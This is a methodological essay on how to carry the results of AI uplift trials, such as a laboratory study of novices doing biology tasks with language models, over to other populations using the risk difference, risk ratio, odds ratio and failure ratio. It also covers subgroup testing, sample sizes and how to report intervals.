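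difference = p0 + s × (1 − p0) − p0 = s × (1 − p0)

The difference is largest for people who would have no chance of succeeding without AI, and it shrinks steadily as the baseline rises because fewer people would fail without it. It falls only from 10 points to 9 between baselines of 0% and 10%, so carrying over the difference between two populations of novices would give nearly the same forecast as carrying over the failure ratio.

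**A common level.** A model might also bring everyone to the same success rate, for example by giving such complete instructions that prior skill no longer matters. If that rate is c:

difference = c − p0

The risk difference falls by one percentage point for each point added to the baseline, and none of the four measures stays constant. An assessor should instead carry over the assisted risk, which does stay constant. For the trial in which risk rose from 20% to 30%, this would mean an assisted risk of 30% for people with a 1% baseline, more than double the highest forecast in the opening table. People whose baseline is already above 30% would presumably ignore the instructions.

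| How the model helps | Baseline | Assisted risk | Difference | Risk ratio | Failure ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improves a required step | 1% | 2.5% | 1.5 points | 2.5 | 0.98 |
| Improves a required step | 18% | 45% | 27 points | 2.5 | 0.67 |
| Opens a second route | 1% | 10.9% | 9.9 points | 10.9 | 0.90 |
| Opens a second route | 60% | 64% | 4 points | 1.07 | 0.90 |
| Lifts everyone to 50% | 1% | 50% | 49 points | 50 | 0.51 |
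| Lifts everyone to 50% | 40% | 50% | 10 points | 1.25 | 0.83 |

None of these cases produces a constant odds ratio, although standard logistic regression assumes one unless the analyst allows the effect to vary. *Shall we count the living or the dead?* gives a reason to doubt that any account of who responds to a model could produce one. Suppose two groups had the same odds ratio because they contained the same share of people whom the model can help. Pooling the groups leaves that share unchanged, so it should leave the odds ratio unchanged too. But if one group goes from 20% to 30% and the other from 70% to 80%, each has an odds ratio of 1.71, while an even mix of the two goes from 45% to 55% and has an odds ratio of 1.49. A constant odds ratio may still fit some data tolerably well, but an assessor can't justify one by listing the traits that make people responsive to the model.

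### Russian roulette and the case for the failure ratio

Epidemiologists who favour the failure ratio for exposures that raise risk often illustrate it with an imaginary trial of Russian roulette, which Colnet and colleagues credit to Huitfeldt. Researchers who don't know how the game works assign some people to play one round and others to wait, then count deaths from any cause over the following weeks. The gun kills one in six of the players who would otherwise have survived that period.

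*Choice of effect measure, extrapolation, and decision-making in patient care* uses Russian roulette as an example. If 1% of people would have died anyway, 17.5% of players die, and the risk difference is 16.5 points. In a population where 10% would have died anyway, adding 16.5 points predicts that 26.5% of players die. The true figure is 25%, because the gun can kill only one sixth of the remaining 90%. Carrying over the risk ratio of 17.5 would predict 175%. Only the failure ratio, here the ratio of the chances of surviving, is the same in both populations. It is five sixths, which is the chance that the revolver does not fire.

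The paper compares the game to a potent new opioid sold to people who can't measure their doses and risk a fatal overdose with each one. In the terms used above, both exposures open a second route to the outcome.

Huitfeldt, Goldstein and Swanson make the argument general with what they call counterfactual outcome state transition parameters. For an uplift trial, two of these matter most. G is the probability that someone who would have succeeded alone also succeeds with the model. H is the probability that someone who would have failed alone still fails with it. Together they give the assisted risk:

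p1 = p0 × G + (1 − p0) × (1 − H)

If the model never makes anyone fail, G is 1 and H is the failure ratio. If H is also the same in two populations, the failure ratio carries over between them, however much their baselines differ.

They illustrate the alternative with a drug that raises the risk of a side effect from 2% to 3%. In a population with a baseline of 10%, a constant risk ratio predicts a risk of 15% and a constant failure ratio predicts 10.9%. In the trial, the drug caused the side effect in 1 of every 98 people who would not otherwise have had it. A risk of 15% would require the drug to cause it in 5 of every 90 such people, more than five times the share, just because other causes are more common in that population.

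The risk ratio and the failure ratio can give very different predictions when an outcome is rare. *Shall we count the living or the dead?* cites an Israeli study of the Pfizer Covid-19 vaccine that reported a risk ratio of 3.2 for myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart. Applying that ratio to a patient with a 1% baseline risk gives a predicted risk of 3.2% after vaccination, while applying the failure ratio from the same study gives about 1.003%. The second figure is more believable if very few people are susceptible to this effect of the vaccine and their susceptibility has little to do with their other risks.

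### Why people would fail without the model

For uplift, the argument depends on how well the analogy with a second route holds. Huitfeldt, Goldstein and Swanson, whose G and H describe what happens when people gain an exposure, acknowledge that the conclusion can reverse if one looks at people losing it instead. One could then assume that, among people who succeed with the model, the share who would also have succeeded alone is the same everywhere. If the model never makes anyone fail, that share is 1 divided by the risk ratio. In the know-how example, it is 0.2 / 0.5, or 40%, at both levels of access.

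In medicine there are reasons to prefer the first viewpoint. *Shall we count the living or the dead?* illustrates them with allergic reactions to penicillin. The risk ratio would be the constant measure only if some people could avoid every kind of severe allergic reaction just by not taking penicillin, which is unrealistic. It is far easier to imagine that some people have a gene that makes them react to penicillin but otherwise has no effect.

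Huitfeldt suggests that evolution explains the asymmetry. Our ancestors didn't take modern drugs, so genes that mattered only when someone took a drug faced no selection and could persist in part of the population. Genes with strong effects without the drug would have spread to everyone or died out. The rule has exceptions even in biology. Huitfeldt, Goldstein and Swanson think a different measure might better describe how fresh fruit affects scurvy if some people could still make their own vitamin C, as our distant ancestors could.

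This reasoning is much weaker when the outcome is completing a difficult task. The pattern that looks absurd for penicillin is ordinary here. Someone who has the equipment, money and time but can't work out the method is certain to fail without the model. Natural selection also doesn't explain who has access to a laboratory. Sheps's rule of counting the people whom the exposure could have affected is still sensible, but a chatbot could not have affected many of the people who would fail without it, because they lack something it doesn't provide.

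Hong and colleagues gave every participant in their laboratory trial a fully equipped laboratory. In a hypothetical trial of this kind, the success rate rises from 20% to 30%, but only 5% of the deployment population could get the equipment. If those people are otherwise like the participants, the population's success rate rises from 1% to 1.5%, exactly as a constant risk ratio predicts. A constant failure ratio would give 13.4%, which can't be right because it exceeds the share of people who have the equipment.

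The two mechanisms can be combined. Let a be the share of people who have everything the task requires except know-how. Suppose the model supplies the know-how to a fixed share m of those who would otherwise lack it, and that know-how is unrelated to having the other things. Then:

gain = m × (a − p0)

Here a − p0 is the share of people who would fail only because they lack know-how. In the trial everyone had the equipment, so a is 100% and m is 10 / 80, or 12.5%. The table applies this to four populations with the same baseline of 1%.

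| Have everything except know-how | Of these, would work out the method alone | Baseline | Assisted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 1% | 1.5% |
| 20% | 5% | 1% | 3.4% |
| 50% | 2% | 1% | 7.1% |
| 100% | 1% | 1% | 13.4% |

The top row is the forecast from the risk ratio, and the bottom row is the forecast from the failure ratio. The forecast varies ninefold even though the baseline stays the same, so an assessor needs to know both how often people succeed unaided and why the rest fail.

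The forecast depends partly on how the assessor defines the population. Righetti's estimates for bioterrorism exclude people who could never afford the equipment. Among the rest, a low baseline reflects a lack of skill or persistence more than a lack of money, which moves the forecast towards the bottom row. An assessment that counts every chatbot user would be nearer the top row.

*Choice of effect measure, extrapolation, and decision-making in patient care* gives a rule of thumb that, for exposures that raise risk, the risk difference should be smaller in a population with a higher baseline. The combined formula shows that this holds for roulette, and for uplift when people differ mainly in know-how. If the higher baseline comes from better access to equipment, the risk difference will be larger.

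### When the model misleads people

The case for the failure ratio also requires monotonicity, which here means that access to the model never makes anyone fail who would have succeeded without it. Huitfeldt, Goldstein and Swanson say monotonicity must be judged separately for each outcome. The heart drug amiodarone prevents irregular heartbeats in some patients and causes them in others, so its effect on heart rhythm isn't monotonic. It can also scar the lungs, but it is unlikely to prevent scarring in anyone, so monotonicity is a reasonable assumption for that side effect.

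A chatbot that gives some wrong answers is more like amiodarone, which can either correct or cause an abnormal heart rhythm, because it can help some people and mislead others. Many combinations of people helped and people misled would produce the trial's success rates of 20% without the chatbot and 30% with it. If the chatbot misleads a tenth of those who would have succeeded without it, the rest of that group makes up 18% of participants. To reach 30%, the chatbot must also help another 12% of participants succeed, which is 15% of those who would have failed without it. Each row of the table fits the trial equally well, and the last two columns assume that the same shares apply in the new population.

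| Would-be successes misled | Would-be failures helped | Assisted risk at a 1% baseline | Assisted risk at an 80% baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12.5% | 13.4% | 82.5% |
| 10% | 15% | 15.8% | 75% |
| 50% | 25% | 25.3% | 45% |
| 100% | 37.5% | 37.1% | 7.5% |

Under these assumptions, the failure ratio's forecast is a minimum for populations with a lower baseline than the trial's and a maximum for more skilled populations. Novices include few would-be successes for the model to mislead, so little of its help is offset. If the model misleads only a tenth of would-be successes, it still lowers the success rate of people whose baseline is above 60%, although it helped the trial's participants on average.

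Huitfeldt, Goldstein and Swanson give an example of a similar reversal. A treatment prevents the outcome in 95% of those who would otherwise have it and causes it in 1% of the rest. It appears to double the risk in a trial with a baseline of 0.5%, but cuts the risk by about three quarters in a population with a baseline of 5%.

The two success rates can't rule out the bottom row of the table, even though no useful model would cause everyone who could succeed alone to fail. They also can't distinguish the top row from the second. Researchers could narrow the range by reading participants' conversations with the model and checking how often a wrong answer ended a promising attempt. They could also have each person try several similar tasks, some with the model and some without, to see whether people who usually succeed alone do worse with help.

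Skilled people have the most successes to lose, but they are also the best placed to notice a bad answer and ignore it. So probably few people are misled in the group where this would make the forecast most wrong. *Shall we count the living or the dead?* argues that the failure ratio stays roughly constant if the exposure has the opposite effect on only a few people. Cinelli and Pearl, in *Generalizing Experimental Results by Leveraging Knowledge of Mechanisms*, derive bounds for the effect in a new population when some of the assumptions fail.

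Even if the model misleads nobody, the failure ratio can differ between groups because some would-be failures are easier to help than others. A trained person who fails may have needed only one good answer, while a novice may have been far from succeeding. The model would then prevent a larger share of failures in groups with higher baselines, and the failure ratio from a trial of trained people would exaggerate the gain among novices. Misled people make the same forecast too low, and nobody knows which effect is larger. *Shall we count the living or the dead?* recommends adjusting for markers of a link between the baseline and how easily failures are helped, or testing how sensitive the result is to that link.

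### When nobody knows the mechanism

The obvious objection is that assessors rarely know how a model helps. A chatbot explains methods, spots mistakes and saves time, and may persuade people not to give up. These benefits fit different mechanisms, and their mix could vary from user to user. Advocates of the failure ratio concede much of this. Huitfeldt, Goldstein and Swanson write that in most settings nobody knows the function of the traits that make people susceptible to a treatment. *Shall we count the living or the dead?* describes its argument as purely theoretical and calls for tests of whether the failure ratio is stable in practice.

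They reply that leaving the mechanism out doesn't remove the assumption. Anyone who applies a trial's result to other people assumes that something is the same in both groups, and an analyst who multiplies by the risk ratio out of habit makes as strong an assumption as any other. An analyst who starts from a simple mechanism at least knows what would make the forecast wrong. If the failure ratio differs between two groups, one may contain more people whom the model can help, or more whom it misleads. Researchers can look for either, but they would have no such leads if all they knew was that the odds ratio differed.

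The reply gives a convincing reason to state the assumption, but it doesn't show that a particular mechanism is right. Robertson and colleagues recommend using subject knowledge to choose the assumption before the analysis, then checking how the answer changes if the assumption doesn't hold. For uplift, this means choosing the mechanism before anyone has seen which measure gives the more reassuring forecast.

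Uplift researchers have an advantage over doctors, who usually can't watch a drug work. They can record which step each participant failed at and whether the model helped with it, and they can ask people in the deployment population what they would lack. If most failures in the control arm come from missing know-how, and most people in the deployment population have everything else they need, the failure ratio is the best starting point. If the deployment population mainly lacks things the trial provided, the risk ratio is better. When the evidence fits both possibilities, the assessor should calculate both forecasts, because they can be as far apart as the 1.5% and 13.4% in the opening example.

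Sometimes no measure will be defensible. *Shall we count the living or the dead?* says the remaining option is to carry over the risks themselves. A single published figure can't support the adjustments this requires, so the assessor would need the trial's individual records or a new trial in people closer to the deployment population.

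## Checking whether an effect is constant across users

If a trial included different kinds of users, analysts can use its data to partly test whether a measure of the effect is constant across them. In a subgroup test, they estimate the model's effect separately for each kind of user, such as novices and trained people, and check whether the estimates differ by more than chance would explain. Statisticians call such a difference an interaction.

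A subgroup test checks whether an effect is constant across users on only one scale. The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele notes that an effect can vary on one scale and not on another. Even when it varies on all of them, tests on different scales can disagree. One example is the invented trial with 1,000 people in each arm, where the model raised success from 1% to 4% among novices (500 per arm) and from 20% to 32% among trained users (400 per arm).

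| Scale | Novices | Trained users | P value for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk difference | 3 points | 12 points | 0.005 |
| Risk ratio | 4.0 | 1.6 | 0.07 |
| Failure ratio | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.003 |
| Odds ratio | 4.1 | 1.9 | 0.14 |

The P value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the effect were the same in both groups on that scale. Researchers usually call a value below 0.05 significant. An analyst who tested only the risk difference would report strong evidence that the effect varies, but one who tested only the odds ratio would report no significant variation. The odds ratio more than halves between novices and trained users, but it is imprecise because it depends heavily on the five novices who succeeded without the model.

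### The laboratory trial's subgroup tests

Hong and colleagues ran subgroup tests only on cell culture, because too few participants succeeded at the harder tasks, and they used the odds-ratio scale. Each extra standard deviation of prior biology experience (a little under 5 points on a 30-point questionnaire) multiplied the odds of success by 1.21 in the control arm and by 0.82 in the AI arm. The ratio of these odds ratios is 0.68 (0.82/1.21), so the models raised the odds by less for people with more experience. A ratio of 1 would mean that the odds ratio did not change with experience.

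| Characteristic | Odds multiplier, internet only | Odds multiplier, with models | Ratio of odds ratios (95% interval) | P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior biology experience | 1.21 | 0.82 | 0.68 (0.34 to 1.36) | 0.27 |
| Prior experience with language models | 1.35 | 0.78 | 0.57 (0.28 to 1.16) | 0.12 |
| Non-verbal reasoning | 1.95 | 1.84 | 0.94 (0.39 to 2.27) | 0.90 |

None of the three ratios differs significantly from 1, and Hong and colleagues concluded that they had found no subgroup with a substantially different effect. But the intervals are too wide to show that the effect was the same for everyone. The odds ratio for cell culture in the whole trial was about 1.79. Suppose it was the same for someone with average biology experience. At the lower end of the interval, it would be 5.3 for someone one standard deviation below average, who had practically no experience, and 0.6 for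 someone one standard deviation above, who scored about 9 out of 30. The models would then have greatly raised the first person's odds of success and lowered the second person's. At the upper end, the odds ratios would be 1.3 and 2.4, so the more experienced person would have gained more.

To find out whether an effect differs between two groups, an analyst has to compare the groups directly. A common mistake is to infer a difference because the effect is significant in only one group. For example, reasoning ability significantly predicted success in the control arm (P = 0.020) but not in the AI arm (P = 0.075), yet the odds multipliers were almost the same (1.95 and 1.84). These results therefore don't show that reasoning ability mattered only to people without the models.

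Even if the odds ratio is constant across users, the risk ratio and risk difference will vary with their baseline chance of success. An odds ratio of 1.79 means a risk ratio of 1.25 at the control arm's baseline of 55%, but 1.77 at a baseline of 1%. The risk difference falls from almost 14 percentage points to less than one. Baselines also differ within the trial because they depend on reasoning ability. If someone of average reasoning ability had a 55% chance of success without the models, someone one standard deviation below average would have about a 39% chance, and someone one standard deviation above would have about 71%. With a constant odds ratio of 1.79, their risk ratios would be 1.37 and 1.15, respectively. So if reasoning ability does not modify the odds ratio, it must modify the risk ratio.

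Hong and colleagues also tested whether the effect varied with the number of YouTube searches and found no significant interaction. That test is harder to interpret because participants made the searches after assignment. The AI arm searched the internet less, so the number of searches may be partly a result of having the models. The reasoning test also came at the end of the study, and only 127 people took it.

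The trial provides even less evidence about trained users. It enrolled only novices, and 84% scored 10 or less on the questionnaire. Someone scoring 25 would be more than four standard deviations above the average. If the trend stayed linear up to that score, which there is no reason to assume, the interval for that person's odds ratio would run from about a hundredth of the average participant's odds ratio to almost four times it.

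### How many people a subgroup test needs

Tests for interactions need far more people than tests of the overall effect. If each of two subgroups contains half the participants, each subgroup's estimate has twice the variance of the overall estimate, and the difference between the two has four times the variance of the overall estimate. Detecting a difference between subgroups as large as the overall effect therefore takes about four times as many people, and detecting a difference half that size takes about sixteen times as many.

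The trial had 153 participants. For cell culture, an 80% chance of detecting the observed gain of 13.6 points would require about 390, using a two-sided test at the 5% level. If the gain were 20.4 points in one half of the participants and 6.8 in the other, detecting that 13.6-point difference would require about 1,600 people. Detecting a difference of 6.8 points would require about 6,300.

The interval for biology experience implies a similar sample size. A trial would need roughly 1,000 participants like these for an 80% chance of detecting a true ratio of odds ratios of 0.68.

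Showing that an effect is nearly constant is harder still. A non-significant result isn't enough, because a small enough trial will nearly always produce one. The analyst has to decide beforehand how much variation would be harmless, then show that the confidence interval rules out more than that. Suppose an assessor would accept a ratio of odds ratios between 0.8 and 1.25 for each standard deviation of biology experience. Even if the true ratio were exactly 1, the trial would need about 4,000 people to have an 80% chance that the whole interval fell within those limits.

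The required sample size also depends on the scale. With equal numbers of novices and trained users, the invented trial would need about 1,400 people in total for an 80% chance of detecting the difference in effect between the two groups on the failure-ratio scale, 1,650 on the risk-difference scale, 4,800 on the risk-ratio scale and 7,000 on the odds-ratio scale. Ratios of success look constant in small trials of hard tasks partly because those trials estimate the ratios too imprecisely to show a difference between groups.

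### What medical trials have found

Medicine has far more data on this question. A meta-analysis combines trials of similar treatments, so researchers can check whether the trials' results agree more closely as differences or as ratios. In *Issues in the selection of a summary statistic in meta-analysis* (2002), Jonathan Deeks compared the measures across 551 systematic reviews. On average, risk ratios and odds ratios were more consistent than risk differences, and neither kind of ratio was more consistent than the other.

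*Empirical comparisons of heterogeneity magnitudes* (Zhao, Slate and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison on 64,929 meta-analyses from the Cochrane Library, a collection of systematic reviews in health care. It used I², the percentage of the variation between trials that is due to real differences rather than chance. I² was zero for the risk difference in 48% of the meta-analyses and for the ratios in about 56%. The risk difference had the higher I² in about 40% of cases and the lower in 10 to 15%. In the rest, the values were within one percentage point of each other. A test found significant variation in the difference but not in the ratio in about 10% of the meta-analyses, and the reverse in about 1%.

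Many of the Cochrane meta-analyses came from the same reviews, so they weren't independent. Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern when they kept only the largest meta-analysis from each review, 3,125 in all.

Part of this gap may come from differences in the tests' power. Shrier, Poole and VanderWeele, in *Is the risk difference really a more heterogeneous measure?*, imagined two populations with 75 people in each treatment group. In one population, 20.6% of people have the outcome with or without treatment, while in the other, treatment raises the rate from 27% to 46%. The treatment works in only one population, so its effect varies on every scale. The chance of detecting this variation is 47% with the risk difference but only 35% with the odds ratio. Those percentages match the rejection rates that other researchers had cited as evidence that risk differences vary more. In other examples,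 the odds ratio has the more powerful test.

This objection also partly applies to I², because I² compares real variation with chance variation, and their relative size can depend on the scale. Zhao and colleagues therefore also divided the spread of the true effects by their average size. The risk difference still varied more, although this measure becomes unstable when the average effect is close to zero. They present their findings as supporting evidence rather than a settled answer. The medical data do lean towards ratios, but probably less than the counts of significant tests suggest.

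The data also compare trials rather than users, and trials of the same treatment can differ in dose, length and setting as well as in their patients. A ratio that is stable across trials is therefore only indirect evidence that the ratio is the same for novices and experts within one population. Huitfeldt and colleagues note that nobody has proposed a general biological mechanism that would keep the risk difference, risk ratio or odds ratio constant between populations.

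### Does a wider range make a measure more constant?

In a 2016 letter, Schmidt, Dudbridge and Groenwold accepted the argument about unequal test power but argued that there are also mathematical reasons to expect more variation in risk differences. In their example, a treatment raises a risk from 27% to 46%, an increase of 19 points. In a group with a baseline risk above 81%, the same increase would take the risk past 100%, so the risk difference has to vary.

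*The Differential Geometry of Homogeneity Spaces Across Effect Scales* (Ding and VanderWeele, 2015) calculates how often an effect can be constant across two strata on each scale. Each stratum has a baseline risk and an assisted risk, which gives four probabilities. If three are fixed, there is always a value of the fourth that makes the odds ratio constant. If all combinations of the three are equally likely, a value that makes the risk ratio constant exists in three quarters of cases, and one that makes the risk difference constant exists in two thirds.

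They also treated the four probabilities as coordinates in a four-dimensional space and measured the volume of the region where each measure is constant. The volumes were 1.33 for the risk difference, 1.76 for the risk ratio and 2.47 for the odds ratio. If all four probabilities are below 10%, the rescaled volumes are still 1.33 for the risk difference but 1.76 for both ratios, so the odds ratio loses its advantage over the risk ratio.

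The comparison tells us about real effects only if all the probabilities are equally likely, as Ding and VanderWeele acknowledge. Wang (2022), in *On the homogeneity of measures for binary associations*, argues that even the ranking depends on the choice of coordinates. Fixing the baseline risk restricts the possible risk differences and risk ratios. If one instead fixes the odds product (the odds with treatment multiplied by the odds without it), any risk difference or risk ratio is possible, and the odds ratio has no advantage. Wang also constructs a quantity that makes the risk ratio look more constant than the odds ratio. Its formula is unusual, but real effects need not follow the quantities that people find convenient.

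Wang, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues (2022), in *Rejoinder to discussions on "Instrumental variable estimation of the causal hazard ratio"*, made the same reply to critics who expected the risk difference to vary more because a baseline of 95% leaves little room for an increase. In a similar dispute over the risk ratio, the epidemiologist Suhail Doi and co-authors have argued for replacing it with the odds ratio because the risk ratio depends on the baseline. Their critics answer that odds ratios vary with the baseline too.

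Wang's objection is sound about constancy, because a limit on a measure's possible values doesn't show where the actual values lie. The limit still matters when an assessor applies a risk ratio to a high baseline, but it will rarely rule anything out for novices.

Comparing volumes also can't help us choose between the risk ratio and the failure ratio. Swapping success and failure turns one into the other, so the two have the same volume over the full range of probabilities.

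### Why control-arm rates make a misleading yardstick

With enough trials, a researcher can plot each trial's effect against the success rate in its control arm. A flat line would suggest that the effect doesn't depend on that rate. But the same rate is also used to calculate the effect, which can make the line slope even when the true effect is constant.

Three hypothetical trials test the same model with 50 people in each arm. The true probability of success is 20% without the model and 30% with it in every trial. The control arms record different numbers of successes by chance.

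| Control arm | With the model | Risk difference | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 of 50 (14%) | 15 of 50 (30%) | 16 points | 2.1 |
| 10 of 50 (20%) | 15 of 50 (30%) | 10 points | 1.5 |
| 13 of 50 (26%) | 15 of 50 (30%) | 4 points | 1.2 |

The model appears to help most where the baseline is lowest, although nothing differs between the trials except luck. If the true risk difference is constant, the slope that a simple regression finds will on average be about:

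spurious slope = −(chance variance of control rates) / (total variance of control rates)

When the trials are identical, all the variance in their control rates comes from chance and the slope is −1, as in the table. If half the variance comes from real differences between trials, the slope is −0.5. Larger trials reduce the problem because their control rates vary less by chance.

The correction treats each control arm's true success rate as unknown. The analyst estimates how much of the observed spread is due to chance, then fits a line to the underlying rates and effects instead of the observed ones. Schmid and colleagues (1998) applied this correction to 115 meta-analyses in *An Empirical Study of the Effect of the Control Rate*. The odds ratio was significantly related to the control rate in only 14% of them. The odds ratio wasn't necessarily constant in the other 86%, since Schmid and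 colleagues thought a relation was easier to detect in meta-analyses with at least ten trials and widely varying control rates.

The same problem arises when researchers plot the results of several uplift trials, or of several tasks within one trial, against their control-arm success rates. Within a trial, they can avoid it by grouping people by their scores on a skill test taken before assignment, because chance results in the control arm then can't affect which group a person is in.

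### From treatments that lower risk to help that raises success

Most medical risk ratios compare rates of a bad outcome that the treatment aims to prevent, so their closest equivalent in an uplift trial is the ratio of failure rates. Evidence that medical risk ratios are stable therefore isn't a good reason to assume that the ratio of success rates is stable too.

In a second sample of 114 meta-analyses, Deeks found that treatments meant to prevent an undesirable event gave the largest absolute benefit in trials with the highest baseline rates of that event. A constant risk ratio for the event would produce this pattern. If the pattern carried over to uplift, with failure as the undesirable event, model access would raise success rates by the most percentage points in the groups that fail most often without it. A constant risk ratio for success would instead mean the largest gains are in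 the groups that already succeed most often.

Some medical trials do study help that raises success, such as trials of decision aids, which are leaflets, videos and other tools that explain treatment options to patients. *Factors explaining the heterogeneity of effects of patient decision aids* (Gentles, Stacey and colleagues, 2013) combined 17 trials that measured how many patients could correctly answer questions about the chances of different outcomes. Without the aids, the share who answered correctly ranged from 8% to 77% across trials. The aids multiplied that share by 1.80 on average, but the risk ratio ranged from 1.12 to 5.28 and was usually higher where fewer patients knew the answers beforehand.

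Gentles and colleagues applied a correction for the control-arm problem that one of them had developed. The correction should have removed the pattern if chance had produced it, but the slope of the log odds ratio against the log odds of the baseline steepened slightly, from −0.436 to −0.466. On the corrected line, the odds ratio is about 6.7 at a baseline of 10% and 2.4 at a baseline of 50%, so neither the odds ratio nor the risk ratio was constant.

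Gentles and colleagues did not analyse the failure ratio, but their published figures are enough to calculate it. The table gives averages that are not weighted by trial size.

| Correct without the aid | Trials | Risk difference | Risk ratio | Odds ratio | Failure ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–24% | 6 | 34 points | 3.3 | 6.0 | 0.58 |
| 29–54% | 8 | 23 points | 1.6 | 2.8 | 0.62 |
| 58–77% | 3 | 14 points | 1.2 | 2.3 | 0.58 |

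The average failure ratio hardly changes with the baseline, while the other three measures fall steeply. The aids helped about 40% of the patients who would otherwise have been wrong, whether those patients were most of the group or a minority. This is probably the evidence on constancy closest to uplift, and it favours the failure ratio, which Sheps would have chosen.

This evidence falls well short of proving that the failure ratio is constant across baselines. Individual failure ratios ranged from 0.43 to 0.84. The three trials with the highest baselines also used some of the lowest-rated aids, with quality scores of 16 or 17 out of 32, compared with 21 to 32 in the six trials with the lowest baselines. Better aids might have corrected a larger share of the errors at high baselines, and the failure ratio would then have varied with the baseline.

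The task was also unusually simple. A patient who read the right number could repeat it without equipment, manual skill or weeks of persistence. The results may therefore apply reasonably well to written biology questions, where a model can supply the answer, but poorly to growing a virus in a laboratory.

### A trial designed to answer the question

A trial meant to show how uplift varies would recruit novices, people with some training and specialists. It needs at least three skill levels because the risk difference and the odds ratio can both be constant across two groups with different baselines. Group sizes needn't match the deployment population, since standardisation later weights each group by its share of that population. Roughly equal groups are a reasonable start. If the risk ratio is of particular interest, the researchers should put extra novices in the control arm, because the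 small number of successes among novices there causes most of the ratio's uncertainty.

To check whether an effect is constant across users, researchers would measure participants' skill before randomisation, preferably with a short practical test as well as a questionnaire, and then randomise separately within each skill group. Hong and colleagues randomised separately only within morning and afternoon sessions, to make sure there were enough workstations. By chance, 12 of the 77 people in their AI arm had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification, compared with 3 of the 76 in the control arm. This imbalance matters little to the overall result if the degrees made little difference, but it could make a comparison between graduates and everyone else unreliable.

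Researchers need to choose tasks as carefully as they choose participants. Only nine participants in the laboratory trial completed all three core tasks, so no subgroup analysis of that outcome was possible. If novices never complete a task, it can't be used to estimate their risk ratio, and if specialists always complete it, the model can't raise their success rate. Researchers could pilot several tasks and keep those on which each group sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. Recording how far each person got would add information, though the model may affect progress through the early steps differently from final success.

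Before seeing the results, the researchers would name the few characteristics they planned to test, the scale for each test and how much variation they would regard as harmless. Gentles and colleagues tested only three characteristics to reduce the risk of false findings. Twenty independent tests at the 5% level would produce about one significant result even if no characteristic made a difference.

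Such a trial would be expensive. In the invented example, even the comparison that needs the fewest people requires 1,400, nine times as many as the laboratory trial had, and each participant in the laboratory trial could attend for up to 156 hours. Shorter tasks would help, as would having several laboratories run the same protocol and pool their data.

A smaller trial is still useful if the researchers publish the number of people and successes in each arm for every skill group. Readers can then calculate all four measures with their uncertainty. They can also standardise both risks to another population without assuming a constant effect on any scale, provided that people at each skill level succeed about as often there as in the trial. Readers can't do either with only a ratio of odds ratios, because it doesn't show how often people succeeded.

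## Reporting the result and comparing it with a risk threshold

A risk threshold should be compared with an interval, because a single estimate can fall below the threshold by chance. For completing all three core tasks in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, the 95% intervals run from −9.9 to 6.9 percentage points for the risk difference and from 0.24 to 2.62 for the risk ratio. The test for a difference was far from significant (P = 0.759), but the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. An assessor who wants to know how large the uplift could be should therefore look at the upper ends of the intervals.

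### Carrying an interval to another baseline

The upper limits give different worst cases in a population with a different baseline risk. The failure ratio, calculated from the trial's counts, is 1.01, with an interval of roughly 0.94 to 1.10. Its lower limit is the worst case, because fewer failures mean more successes. The table shows the assisted risk at each measure's worst-case limit.

| Baseline risk | Difference of 6.9 points | Risk ratio of 2.624 | Failure ratio of 0.937 |
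|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.9% | 2.6% | 7.2% |
| 6.6% (the trial) | 13.5% | 17.3% | 12.5% |
| 30% | 36.9% | 78.7% | 34.4% |

At a baseline of 1%, the difference allows a gain of 6.9 points and the risk ratio only 1.6. At 30%, the risk ratio allows almost 49 points. The two give the same gain where:

p0 × (2.624 − 1) = 6.9 points, so p0 = 4.2%

The risk difference gives the larger bound below that baseline, and the risk ratio gives the larger bound above it. An assessor who always carries over the ratio will therefore be least cautious about novices.

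The limits differ even at the trial's own baseline because the control arm's rate is uncertain. A true ratio as high as 2.6 is most plausible if the control arm's observed rate of 6.6% was, by chance, higher than its true rate. Multiplying 6.6% by 2.624 therefore combines the high ratio with a baseline that is probably too high for it.

Hong and colleagues also report that their pooled statistical model excludes effects above about 2.6-fold for an average task. A 2.6-fold increase would raise a 1% baseline to only 2.6%, but a 30% baseline to 78%. They warn against using the results to estimate worst-case risk from frontier models, partly because people may build better tools around the models. The intervals don't account for such tools because they cover only chance variation in the trial.

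### When nobody in the control arm succeeds

Suppose none of 50 participants succeeds without the model and 4 of 50 succeed with it. The risk ratio is undefined because the risk without the model is zero. Analysts commonly add half a success and half a failure to each arm, which gives a ratio of 9. Adding a tenth of each gives 41, and adding one of each gives 5, so the ratio depends largely on the constant the analyst chooses.

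The Koopman method, which Hong and colleagues used for their ratios, needs no added constant. In this example it gives an interval from about 1.1 to infinity. This interval accurately reflects the uncertainty, but it has no finite upper bound, so it can't show that a model is below any limit on the ratio. The risk difference is 8 percentage points, and the Newcombe method, which Hong and colleagues used for differences, gives an interval from about −0.6 to 19.

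A Bayesian analysis also produces a finite ratio, because it starts with a prior distribution for the baseline success rate. When there are no baseline successes, the upper limit of the ratio's interval depends heavily on how much probability the prior puts close to zero. Anyone reporting such a ratio should show it under at least two priors.

If none of 50 people in the control arm succeeds, the true baseline could still be as high as about 7%. With 500 people, that limit falls to about 0.8%. The best remedy is therefore a larger control arm, and the next best is to report the difference together with the highest plausible baseline. If neither arm has any successes, the observed difference is zero, but with 50 people in each arm its interval still runs from −7 to 7 points, so the trial would not rule out a gain of 5 points.

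### Carrying the other uncertainties into the final figure

A standardised result also depends on stratum shares and sometimes on baselines from other sources. Simulation can combine these uncertainties:

1. For each stratum and arm, draw a plausible success rate. With x successes among n people, a common choice is a beta distribution with parameters x + 0.5 and n − x + 0.5, which is narrower for larger groups.
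2. Draw the stratum shares from the range that the evidence supports.
3. If the baselines come from outside the trial, draw those too, and use the drawn effect to calculate each assisted risk.
4. Standardise both risks, then record the difference and the ratio.
5. Repeat this 10,000 times and report the middle 95% of each set of results.

In the earlier three-stratum trial, the standardised difference is 3.4 points (interval roughly 1.6 to 5.3) and the ratio is 2.60 (roughly 1.6 to 4.2). Varying the share of trained users in the population from 2% to 7% keeps the estimated difference between 3.2 and 3.7 points. Almost all the uncertainty comes from the small number of successes among novices, so a better user survey would hardly narrow the interval.

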